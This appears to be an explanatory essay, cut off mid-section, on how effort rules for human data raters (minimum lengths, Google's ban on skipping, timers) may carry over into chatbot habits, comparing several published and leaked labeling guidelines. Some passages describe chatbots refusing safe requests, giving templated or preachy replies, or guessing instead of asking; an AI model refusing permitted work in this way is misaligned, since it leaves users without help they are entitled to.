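# How anti-shirking rules for human raters end up shaping model dispositions

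## What raters do and why their effort is policed

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can continue a document but does not reliably answer a request. To turn it into an assistant, companies train it further on the work of people who write sample answers or judge a model's answers. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers, and many of them work for contractors rather than for the company whose model they help train. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a news report on the better-paid part of this workforce, lists office professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with recent advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do the work on the side.

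Raters follow written labeling guidelines, which include some rules meant to stop careless work. A guideline may set a minimum length for answers or forbid raters to skip a task. Models learn how to behave from the answers and verdicts that raters produce under these rules, so a model might pick up habits from rules meant only to make raters work carefully.

### Three jobs and the training they feed

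Some raters write demonstrations, which are examples of the answers a good assistant should give. They receive a prompt, such as a question or a request for an email or a piece of code, and write a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word of the rater's response, until the model produces similar answers to similar prompts. The model receives only the text, with no information about why the rater wrote it that way.

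Other raters compare two answers to the same prompt, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and mark which is better, often on a scale of five or eight steps. Developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that comparison is preferred because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the other answer and both may be wrong.

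The company uses many such preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a number predicting how much raters would like a given answer. It then trains the assistant, which engineers in this setting call the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Developers can also skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs.

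The remaining job is scoring, in which a rater reads one answer at a time and grades it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy, tone and completeness. The grades can be used as training data or to test how good the current version is. Language models used as graders, or machine graders, can now do much of this work.

Human data is expensive. Lambert describes a preference-data contract of about $500,000 as small. Before delivery starts, the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Most of this process is not public. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods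 used to collect it, so anyone trying to trace a model's habit to a specific instruction has only incomplete evidence.

An invented case illustrates the hypothesis. Suppose a vendor pays people to write demonstrations and notices that some of them have found a shortcut. Given a vague request like "Plan a trip for my family", they reply "Where would you like to go?" and submit the task. The vendor adds a guideline forbidding replies that ask a question. This ends the shortcut, but it also stops workers from asking clarifying questions when a request could mean several things. The dataset now holds thousands of vague requests, each with a full answer based on guesses. A model trained on it also guesses and never asks, because nothing in the demonstrations shows that the rule was meant to prevent shirking rather than to define a good answer.

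This happens only if the instructions change how raters behave, the raters' behavior changes the dataset, and training on that dataset produces the habit. Any of these steps can fail, for example because raters ignore the rule or a developer dilutes the affected data with other data. The habit may also have a different cause, most obviously that a company wants an assistant that answers at once.

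### Hidden effort

Economists call it shirking when a worker puts in less effort than the job requires and the employer cannot easily see it. The usual model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who must put in the effort to do it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) applies this model to data work as a game in which the company first decides how it will check the work and what it will pay. Knowing this, the rater chooses how much effort to commit. The company cannot observe that choice, which may suit the rater better than the company, a problem known as moral hazard. To counter it, the company can inspect a sample of the work, for example by slipping in "golden questions", test items whose answers it already knows, and it can tie pay to the result.

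What does a careless label look like? Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model it as a coin flip. When raters attend to a pair, they choose the first answer with the probability $p$ that the population at large would choose it; when they do not, they choose it with probability one half. If a rater attends to a share $\eta$ of the pairs, the chance that the first answer wins is

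$$\eta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta).$$

Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A. A rater who attends to half the pairs and guesses on the rest picks A 65% of the time, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why preference work is harder to check than tasks such as labeling photographs. There is often no true answer, since two raters can disagree in good faith, and each rater's effect on the finished model shows up late and mixed with everyone else's. They find that the common method of quality control, comparing raters' labels with an expert's, performs poorly here, and they propose checking whether raters answer the same way when they see an item again. They also compare ways of paying raters. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of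 checked items. With pay that rises in proportion to measured quality, the loss shrinks much faster, as $1/n$, and no other contract improves on that rate.

Lazy work usually skews the labels in a particular direction. If raters who shirked all chose at random instead, a company could make up for it by buying more labels, and would have little need for rules about what an answer must contain. The measures against shirking also skew the labels in a particular direction.

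Most jobs consist of several tasks that compete for the worker's attention, and the employer can measure some of them far better than others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who drills pupils for the test while neglecting everything else. The model also explains why firms often pay a flat wage even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. A flat wage does not draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

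A company can easily measure the length of a rater's answer, but it is very hard to tell whether the rater looked up a drug's dosage before writing it down. A company that enforces length should therefore expect longer answers and, if writing and checking compete for the same time, less checking.

Survey researchers explain similar behavior without assuming bad faith. In 1991, Jon Krosnick applied Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to respondents who settle for a passable answer when the best one would take more thought. To answer well, respondents have to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to the options on offer. They cut these steps short when the question is hard, when they have little practice in thinking about the subject, or when they do not much care. They may take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts,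 give every item the same score or answer at random. Krosnick also counted "don't know" among the shortcuts, since it ends the work at once.

"Don't know" is an awkward item on that list because it can be an honest answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, draws on the same research to raise the opposite worry, that people with no opinion often supply one anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes dramatically once a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. An employer cannot tell whether a rater who declines a task is being lazy or honestly admitting that they don't know, and a rule against declining prevents both.

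### How steady raters are, and who does the writing

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how consistently raters judge similar items in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored AI answers or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of these pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown the same neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87, then 54. That reply could be read as either balanced or evasive.

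In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. A manual review attributed 25 of these to raters having no real preference about the content, and 14 to raters making up a preference on the spot from whatever struck them. Only four looked like confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 points to an answer that repeated the prompt. On this reading, carelessness is a small part of the problem, and the paper adds that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. The sorting depends on interpretation, though, since random clicks look the same whether the rater found nothing to judge in a greeting or wanted to save time.

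The researchers measured how consistent each PluriHarms rater was by dividing the spread of the rater's harm scores within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the spread expected from a random draw of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers also simulated panels of five, a size they consider typical of practice. Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

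The unsteady ratings lean toward leniency, unlike the coin flips in Liu and colleagues' model, so collecting more labels of the same kind will not cancel the bias. However, the measure of inconsistency also penalizes raters who use good judgment to distinguish a mild prompt from a severe one on the same theme. The study also leaves open whether a reward model would improve if developers dropped or discounted inconsistent raters. It did find that age, politics, education and similar traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so a company cannot solve the problem at the hiring stage.

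Raters whose task is to write can take a different shortcut and have a chatbot write for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar each to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 people, recorded keystrokes, and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones written before its release. The classifier attributed between 33% and 46% of the summaries to a chatbot, depending on how certain it was required to be. The margin of error is wide because there were so few texts (20% to 45% around the lower figure, 31% to 61% around the higher), but at the strict setting the classifier labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

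A larger follow-up on another platform, Prolific, had a similar result. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a chatbot when given no instructions about it. The researchers then split 720 workers among nine conditions that combined requests not to use one with obstacles such as showing the abstract as an image. A direct request together with the image reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vague appeal to summarize "in your own words" had almost no effect.

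In the follow-up, chatbot summaries were better by the study's own measure, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried essential information, against 31.2% for human summaries. They were also much more alike. Among workers who wrote their own summaries, those who had received the direct request kept fewer keywords. These results matter for effort rules because an employer who looked only at the finished summaries would prefer the ones from workers who cheated. Both studies date from the summer of 2023, and the researchers warned that their estimates would age quickly as tools and norms changed.

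Pasting in a chatbot's answer also defeats the older effort rules, because a chatbot easily reaches a minimum length and rarely leaves a field blank. Where this kind of shirking is common, a length rule no longer catches shirkers, but diligent raters still have to follow it. Pasting could also produce the habits that the hypothesis is meant to explain, because a model trained on a dataset full of pasted answers would pick up an earlier chatbot's manner regardless of what the guidelines said.

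### Controls on the worker and controls on the work

The workers on Mechanical Turk read two instructions meant to secure their effort. One required a summary of at least 100 words, and the other said the researchers would check some of the summaries by hand. Workers who believe the warning may write more carefully, but it doesn't require their text to take any particular form. Every summary from a worker who obeys the length rule, careful or careless, has at least 100 words. A model trained on these summaries is therefore repeatedly exposed to the effect of the length rule but never to the warning about inspection.

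Most ways of policing raters control either the worker or the work. Pay, bonuses, hidden test items, checks of agreement between raters, and timers control the worker, who formally remains free to give any answer or verdict. Controls on the work set requirements for the product, such as a minimum length, a ban on skipping, or a written justification for each verdict. Only controls on the work can enter the training data directly, so they are the natural place to look for effort rules that turn into model habits.

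Checks on raters' effort can also influence their verdicts. Although a written justification may never reach the model, since the reward model needs only the verdict, raters who have to defend each choice in writing may come to favor an answer whose advantage is easy to describe, such as an extra step or an example the other answer lacks, over one that is better in a way that is hard to name. Hidden test items have a similar side effect, because each one reflects the company's idea of the right verdict, and a rater who fails a few learns what the company likes. Agreement checks reward raters for guessing what other raters will choose. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning applies in each case, since raters shift toward whatever the check measures.

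Timers are the most important of the mixed cases, and most of the public evidence about them comes from Google's raters. In 2023 contractors for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task with a question, an AI answer and several source passages. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarized the investigation, quotes the guidelines for one type of task: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Raters were to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. In one training example, they had to judge Bard's advice on the dosage of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

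Two years later, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, described much the same conditions. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A fact-checker on Google projects described having five minutes per task under close monitoring. Another worker recalled having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video might be three hours long, without pay for any extra time. The union has an interest in such findings, and the survey covers several companies besides Google, but the interviews agree with what other workers at other contractors had earlier told Bloomberg about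 time limits.

A timer meant to enforce effort penalizes slow raters, whether they are idling or being careful. It can also change which answers win, because a rater with three minutes cannot verify a dosage and has to judge by fluency, layout and a confident tone. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn to score those features highly. The effect on length is harder to predict, since a long answer looks thorough at a glance but takes longer to read, which a hurried rater may resent. Neither report compared verdicts with and without a time limit, so the timer's effect on preferences remains an inference, though a fairly safe one where fact-checking is concerned.

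### Google's ban on skipping

The clearest public case of a control on raters' work comes from December 2024, when GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, told the contractors who evaluated Gemini's answers that Google had changed a rule. Until then, raters were supposed to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new wording, which TechCrunch obtained and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reprinted, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the background. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater without scientific training could previously have skipped.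 Raters could still skip tasks if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to somebody better qualified. It probably also helped raters who had too little time. In a Communications Workers of America survey, more than 60% of respondents said they skip or escalate tasks at least once in a while because the estimated time is too short, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. A rater who has five minutes for a task and can't skip it has to hurry.

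Neither outlet reports why Google made the change. It may have wanted to stop raters from skipping hard tasks, or to get through the queue faster. A Google spokesperson offered a third explanation, that raters without subject knowledge can still give useful feedback on things like formatting. Whatever the motive, the rule replaces missing verdicts in the data with verdicts from raters who may have been able to judge only an answer's surface features. Developers could correct for this by using the rater's note about missing knowledge to discount the rating. If the note is lost when the verdict is converted to a number, a layperson's rating of a cardiology answer counts as much as a cardiologist's.

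In a reply that Engadget added to its story, Google said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working. If that is true of the Gemini contractors' ratings, they are not used as training data, and the ban on skipping cannot have taught Gemini anything directly. But the statement covers raters "across many different Google products and platforms", not this group in particular, and it rules out only a direct effect. If a company measures several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best ratings, its raters still shape the model indirectly.

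Even then, the rule would not directly make Gemini answer every question, because it only forbade raters to decline tasks. It could have that effect only if raters who lacked the expertise for a task preferred confident-sounding answers to answers that admit a limit. That is plausible for raters who can judge only style, but neither report contains ratings from before and after the change that would show it.

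## What published labeling guidelines say about length, refusals and questions

Unlike the hypothetical vendor's rules, the best-known public guidelines don't forbid questions as a way to catch lazy workers. Several companies tell raters that a question can be the best reply to an unclear request.

In 2022 OpenAI published part of its instructions for raters evaluating InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. LAION's *Guidelines* are for volunteers on OpenAssistant, a chatbot project, who wrote prompts and answers and ranked each other's work. The project's dataset came out in April 2023. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), from two months later, is a short sheet on choosing between two answers, for raters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Mercor, a company that supplies raters, has an undated manual called *Writing great instructions*, which includes a sample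 guide for people who write demonstrations. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* is a sample guide for people who write prompts and rank the answers (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback).

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the detailed guidelines behind NVIDIA's dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Apple has kept its manual confidential, but Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarizes a leaked 170-page version dated January 27, 2025. *Project Omni*, an undated document that names neither its author nor the client, is for raters who talk to chatbots playing a character and choose between their replies.

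In the table, O marks an output criterion, E an effort rule and B a rule that is both. Rules that allow or require raters to skip a task have no letter, because they neither require effort nor describe an answer. A dash means the published text has no rule on that topic.

| Guidelines | Job | Short answers | Long answers | Refusals | Admitted ignorance | Clarifying questions | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
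| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | Final evaluation | – | Avoid long or rambling answers (O) | – | Refute a false premise instead of calling the matter unclear (O) | Ask if the instruction is too confusing (O) | – |
| LAION, OpenAssistant, 2023 | Writing, rating, ranking | Do not rank by length (O) | Keep replies concise, with relevant detail (O) | Do not dodge a question unless it breaks a guideline (B) | Rank below correct answers, above wrong ones (O) | Ask if the request is unclear (O) | Skip if unable to judge; do not skip a label because a reply is spam (E) |
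| Lambert, Hugging Face, June 2023 | Comparing | Watch for answers that break off (O) | – | Mark down mere promises to do the task (O) | – | Mark down unrequested conversation (O) | Allowed if the topic is unfamiliar |
| Mercor, samples, undated | Writing, ranking | No "short, unhelpful answers" (B) | Needless detail is an error (O) | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025 | Rating, comparing | Mark down missing information; prefer the shorter in a tie (O) | Mark down irrelevant detail (O) | Tick a box for unwarranted refusals (O) | No penalty for a correctly explained lack of recent knowledge (O) | May be the best answer (O) | Required for listed kinds of task |
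| Search Engine Land on Apple, January 2025 | Rating, comparing | Bad if too short to help (O) | Bad if overly verbose (O) | Bad without a reason; good if polite and the request is unsafe or out of scope (O) | Not reported | Good if the request is ambiguous (O) | Not reported |
| *Project Omni*, undated | Conversing, comparing | – | Mark down repetition (O) | Tag refusals of safe requests (O) | – | – | Do not reject a task if its instructions are clear (E) |

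None of the seven guidelines bans short answers, refusals or clarifying questions outright, and four encourage questions when a request is unclear. Mercor's phrase "short, unhelpful answers" comes closest to a ban, but a short, helpful answer would still pass. The only outright ban in the wider public record is Google's ban on skipping.

### Whose effort the rule concerns

A rule about answers can be an effort rule only if the rater writes the answers. Comparing two model answers takes much the same work whichever one wins, so an instruction to mark down short answers reflects what the company wants from its model. When raters write the answers themselves, a rule against short answers also stops them from submitting one sentence and moving on. The letter B therefore appears only for OpenAssistant and Mercor, whose guidelines cover writing demonstrations.

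The hypothesis depends most on instructions of this kind, but few are public. Meta also paid people to write answers for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it asked them to write responses that were "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless", and to put harmlessness first where a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. All five criteria apply to the response itself, and a careful writer could meet them in one sentence.

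Some rules that look like measures against lazy raters are aimed at chatbots that give lazy-seeming answers. Google's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020) introduced a chatbot called Meena and a way to score it. According to the post, "I don't know" is a sensible response to any question, and chatbots of the time gave it much more often than people do. Google therefore had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two results. A chatbot that always replied "I don't know" could score well on sense but would score close to zero on specificity, for an average of about 50%.

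Meena's specificity score penalizes vague replies, and an employer would worry about the same habit in a rater. But the workers only judged the replies, and the score did not make them work harder. If a later model trained on such judgments avoided vague replies, it would be learning what its developer wanted.

### Length

OpenAI's raters wrote very short demonstrations for InstructGPT. Half of their 12,845 answers to prompts written by contractors had 18 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one). For the 1,533 answers to prompts from users, the median was 39 tokens. Some tasks needed only one word, such as labeling a tweet positive or negative, so these figures are weak evidence of how fully raters answered open questions. But they show that OpenAI did not enforce a substantial minimum length for every answer.

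In its sample guide for demonstration writers, Mercor encourages length more strongly. It tells workers to "provide detailed, thoughtful responses", and its style guide includes a bad example that answers the prompt "photosynthesis?" with "it's how plants make food from sunlight." That response is correct and may be all the person wanted. The good example is much longer and mentions chlorophyll, water and carbon dioxide. Mercor may have objected to the missing capital letter or the casual tone, but a worker who copies the good example will still write the longer answer.

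The same guide asks for a balance between thoroughness and brevity, and its sample rubric classes many unnecessary details as a "major error." Reviewers use this rubric to grade workers' text, and Mercor suggests that clients can reject anything with a major error, so a worker who pads an answer risks having it rejected. Mercor also tells clients that a model's output "does pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce" in ranking and fine-tuning. It offers no experiment to support this, but the advice shows that at least one vendor expects style rules to carry over to the model.

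In its sample guidelines for ranking work, Mercor tells raters to write open-ended prompts "to encourage detailed responses" and to avoid yes/no questions. This makes sense for a client who wants rich answers to compare, but it also means that raters rarely see a question best answered in one word. The dataset can therefore lean toward long answers even if no rater marks down brevity, and the reward model gets little evidence that a short answer can win.

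NVIDIA tried to keep length alone from deciding which answer raters preferred. Raters take points off for missing information when an answer is too short and for irrelevant content when it is padded. Only in a tie should they slightly prefer the shorter answer because of its length. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, had already scored verbosity separately from helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, so raters could mark an answer as wordy without also marking it as unhelpful.

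The minimum length in NVIDIA's guidelines applies to the rater's own writing. For each answer, raters must write 50 to 250 words explaining their helpfulness score, and another 10 to 50 words explaining which answer they prefer. This is strictly a rule about rater effort, and the assistant is not meant to imitate these explanations.

Comparing the dataset with its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, gives rare evidence that raters follow a written rule about length. The earlier guidelines did not limit the explanation of a preference to one or two sentences, and raters wrote 483 characters on average. With the limit, the average fell to 215. The tasks and the pool of raters also changed, but the limit is the obvious reason for the drop, and Wang and colleagues give it as the cause.

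Instructions about content seem to redirect raters' attention too. NVIDIA told raters judging code to check whether it had enough comments, and 38.0% of their explanations contained words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think this instruction is the likely reason. But answers to coding prompts were also longer, at about 2,100 characters compared with 1,700, which may have given raters more reason to mention length.

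It is hard to verify that raters ignore style when told to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons raters gave for their choices. Only 5.9% of explanations mentioned stylistic factors, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. But raters swayed by a neat layout may still write that an answer was more complete, especially if the guidelines told them that completeness is what counts.

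Under OpenAssistant's rules, contributors must not rank replies by length and should penalize those that bury the requested information under unnecessary detail. But they should also penalize replies without adequate warnings or caveats, which favors longer text on any subject with some risk. Under Apple's manual, as Search Engine Land describes it, a long answer is good if it is relevant and free of distractions. The rating software does not let a rater give the top satisfaction score to an overly verbose response.

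### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

Nearly all the guidelines that mention refusals distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. OpenAssistant's writers may not dodge a question "unless it violates a guideline". NVIDIA gives the lowest correctness score to an answer that makes no attempt at the task "for no good reason", but says that a response can be helpful without doing what the user asked if it explains why. *Project Omni* has separate tags for false refusals, preachy answers and templated answers, which are generic advice that would suit many people equally well. One example of a templated answer is a reply to a nervous person made up of phrases like "Confidence comes from within".

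Hugging Face's sheet covers a less obvious way of not answering, where the response only says that the assistant can do the task. This resembles a worker who accepts a job and never does it, but the raters are comparing model outputs, so the rule again applies to the model.

Companies ask for refusals when safety is the concern. Futurism summarizes a report by the magazine Inc. on guidelines for workers from Surge AI, a data-labeling company, last updated in July 2024. Under these guidelines, a chatbot should not answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general, high-level explanation of how people avoid security. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, so it may never have been used to train a commercial model.

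Rules about which prompts enter a dataset may have a greater effect than these criteria. NVIDIA's raters must flag and skip requests for unsafe content, for medical, legal or financial advice, for copyrighted text, and for things the models may be unable to do, such as opening a web page. They must skip unsafe requests even in fiction, such as when a novelist asks what a character would need to build a bomb. OpenAssistant's contributors may not write prompts that leave the assistant no choice but to refuse. Without such prompts, most of the refusals left in the data are probably mistakes. A reward model trained only on this data could learn to score refusals low in general, even though nobody told raters that refusing is wrong. A developer can counter this by adding data in which refusing is the right answer.

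The guidelines protect admissions of ignorance more than the hypothesis would suggest. OpenAssistant's ranking rule places "I don't know" below a correct answer and above an incorrect one. NVIDIA does not penalize a model for declining to name the winner of the 2024 European football championship if it correctly explains that its knowledge ends earlier. OpenAI's example for InstructGPT concerns a different kind of uncertainty. When asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the false premise instead of beginning its answer with "It's not totally clear".

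OpenAssistant's ordering works only if the rater knows which answers are wrong. A rater who cannot tell may well rank a confident error above an honest "I don't know". LAION partly guards against this by telling contributors not to rate a reply when they are unsure it is accurate. Google removed that safeguard for Gemini's raters when it barred them from skipping. Two sets of guidelines that both favor honesty could therefore produce different data if only one allows skipping.

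### Clarifying questions

The guidelines that encourage questions set different thresholds for asking them. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to ask for clarification and explain the problem if an instruction was "too confusing". LAION sets a lower threshold for OpenAssistant writers, who should ask whenever an answer could conflict with another reading of the prompt. NVIDIA's raters should generally prefer an answer that addresses an ambiguity, but they may tick the box for an overlooked ambiguity only if the response is confusing or misleading as a result, and not if it follows a natural reading of the prompt.

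If a user wrote "Plan a trip for my family", an OpenAssistant writer would probably have to ask where the family wants to go and how much it can spend. An OpenAI rater could accept a sample itinerary, because nothing about the request is confusing. OpenAI also wanted outputs to answer the question users "meant to ask", which encourages intelligent guessing. But it warned against inventing context. If a user provides an email and asks for a polite reply, for example, the model should not make up that the user is busy this week but free next weekend.

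Raters who see only one exchange may regard a question as an unfinished answer. To address this, NVIDIA tells them to assume that the conversation may continue, so a question can be the best response. According to Search Engine Land, Apple's manual has a similar criterion under user satisfaction, which is whether the assistant seeks clarification when a request is ambiguous.

OpenAI has supported clarifying questions since InstructGPT. In May 2024 it published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The draft states that OpenAI intended data labelers to use it as guidelines, and that parts of it drew on documents already in use for RLHF. By default, the assistant was to have a chatty style "with clarifying questions", but developers could turn this off for uses where nobody would be there to reply. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists "ask clarifying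 questions as appropriate" among the ways to avoid pursuing the wrong goal, as when an assistant told to clean up a computer desktop deletes all the files.

Hugging Face's sheet is the exception, though perhaps only by accident. Lambert tells raters to mark down a response that "turns into a conversation between the AI and a Human" if the prompt did not ask for one. This rule probably refers to a fault of early chatbots, which would write the user's next message as well as their own. But a hurried rater could apply it to a clarifying question, and nothing else on the sheet rules out that reading.

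OpenAssistant's rule for prompt writers comes closer to the hypothesized mechanism. The project tells people writing answers to ask when a request is unclear, but it also forbids prompts "without a clear request". Mercor's ranking sample likewise requires a clear purpose and any necessary context. These rules make sense as protection against lazy prompts, and to that extent they are effort rules. But they also remove many of the occasions on which a good assistant would ask a question, so a contributor may follow every instruction about clarifying questions and rarely write one.

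A model trained on such data would see many clear requests answered directly and few unclear ones met with questions. It could learn to answer at once even if no rule banned questions, just as it could learn to favor long answers from a dataset of open-ended prompts. How far this happened with OpenAssistant depends on how many unclear prompts got through anyway, which can't be determined from the guidelines. Ambiguity was uncommon but far from absent in OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, where raters marked as ambiguous 5.1% of the training prompts for demonstrations and 7.9% of those for comparisons.

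### Rules that bind only the rater

Most of the effort rules in these documents concern reading, checking and finishing the task. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* reminds contributors to open long replies in full and to compare every reply, not just pick the best and worst. NVIDIA prohibits raters from copying AI-generated text and encourages them to check facts with web searches. *Project Omni* requires at least two prompts outside the chatbot's area of expertise and two meant to trip it up. If a reply is in the wrong language, its raters must label the reply as bad rather than reject the task.

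Rules about skipping vary the most. Lambert asks raters to do some light research on an unfamiliar topic "or feel free to skip the task". Google's original rule for Gemini's raters was similar, so the later ban on skipping reversed a practice that other developers had also followed.

Developers also manage raters' effort in ways other than written guidelines. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly by testing how well they agreed with its researchers and how well they wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts. For the 2023 HelpSteer data, at least two people reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks. Screening and review leave a company with less need to forbid short answers or questions, which may be one reason such bans are rare in published guidelines.

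### How much remains hidden

Another possible reason is that the bans are in documents outsiders cannot see. A developer's guidelines describe the data it wants, while the vendor that hires the workers has its own training courses, messages and rules for rejecting work. An outright ban on stalling with questions would be more likely to appear in the vendor's materials.

Ratings in the NVIDIA data may have depended partly on the vendor. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in other languages. Both groups used largely the same guidelines and the same scale, but Scale's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often rated the answers close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgments. They add that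 the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

The leaks give some idea of how much material stays private. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, thousands of pages in total, that anyone with the link could open. That is many more documents than developers have published on purpose. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, some of which dealt with Bard's difficulty in answering complex questions.

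Even a complete leaked manual shows the rules at only one moment. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* lists three versions of Apple's manual between September 2024 and January 2025, with no major changes. According to 9to5Mac, the Apple contractor TransPerfect told Politico that it had received more than 70 updates over a year and that none changed any policy.

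The InstructGPT excerpt has a related limitation, because it comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. OpenAI reported that, while collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that priority for the final evaluation. The advice to ask about confusing instructions may not have applied when raters produced the data that trained the model. A rater told to put helpfulness first might have been more inclined to reward a direct answer.

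The public sample is also unlikely to be typical. Research groups publish guidelines they are willing to defend, Mercor publishes samples to attract clients, and reporters pick out the most striking parts of leaked manuals. The newest dated texts in the sample are from 2025. Seven sets of guidelines that don't ban questions are therefore good evidence that developers can manage without a ban, but weak evidence about how often vendors impose one.

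Developers may already have records that could show whether anti-shirking rules for raters shape model dispositions. Mercor advises clients to number each version of their instructions and note which version applied to each task. A developer that did so could compare the answers its raters wrote before and after a new rule, then train one model on each set.

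## How a rule for workers enters the training signal

The instruction sheet doesn't go into the training data, so a rule on it can affect the model only by changing what raters write or which answers they prefer, or by leading the company to discard some of their work.

### Written answers and rejected work

Suppose a vendor requires at least 50 words per answer, but the best answer to 200 of its 1,000 prompts has fewer than 20. A rater asked "What is the capital of Australia?" writes "Canberra" and then must add about 50 more words, perhaps on the city's history. The finished dataset has no short answers, and the 200 padded ones contain more than 6,000 surplus words in total.

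In supervised fine-tuning, the model also learns when to stop. It ends an answer by predicting an end marker, much as it predicts the next word, and in this dataset the marker never comes before the fiftieth word. Training therefore makes early stopping less likely, even for a question that needs one word. The rule changes what the model does by default, but it can probably still write a short reply if a user asks for one, because the original training text included plenty of them.

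Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared asking a chatbot to asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler." On that view, the vendor's rules matter because the model imitates how labelers answer at work, which may differ from how they would answer a friend.

A vendor can also enforce a rule after the rater has finished, by rejecting work that breaks it. The effect then depends on what happens to the prompt. Suppose raters answer 60 of 100 vague requests with a clarifying question, and the vendor rejects all 60. If the vendor sends the tasks back, the raters replace their questions with guesses, and the dataset ends up with 100 vague requests answered by guessing. If it discards the prompts along with the answers, only 40 vague requests remain. The model then trains on fewer guesses, but it still has no example of a clarifying question.

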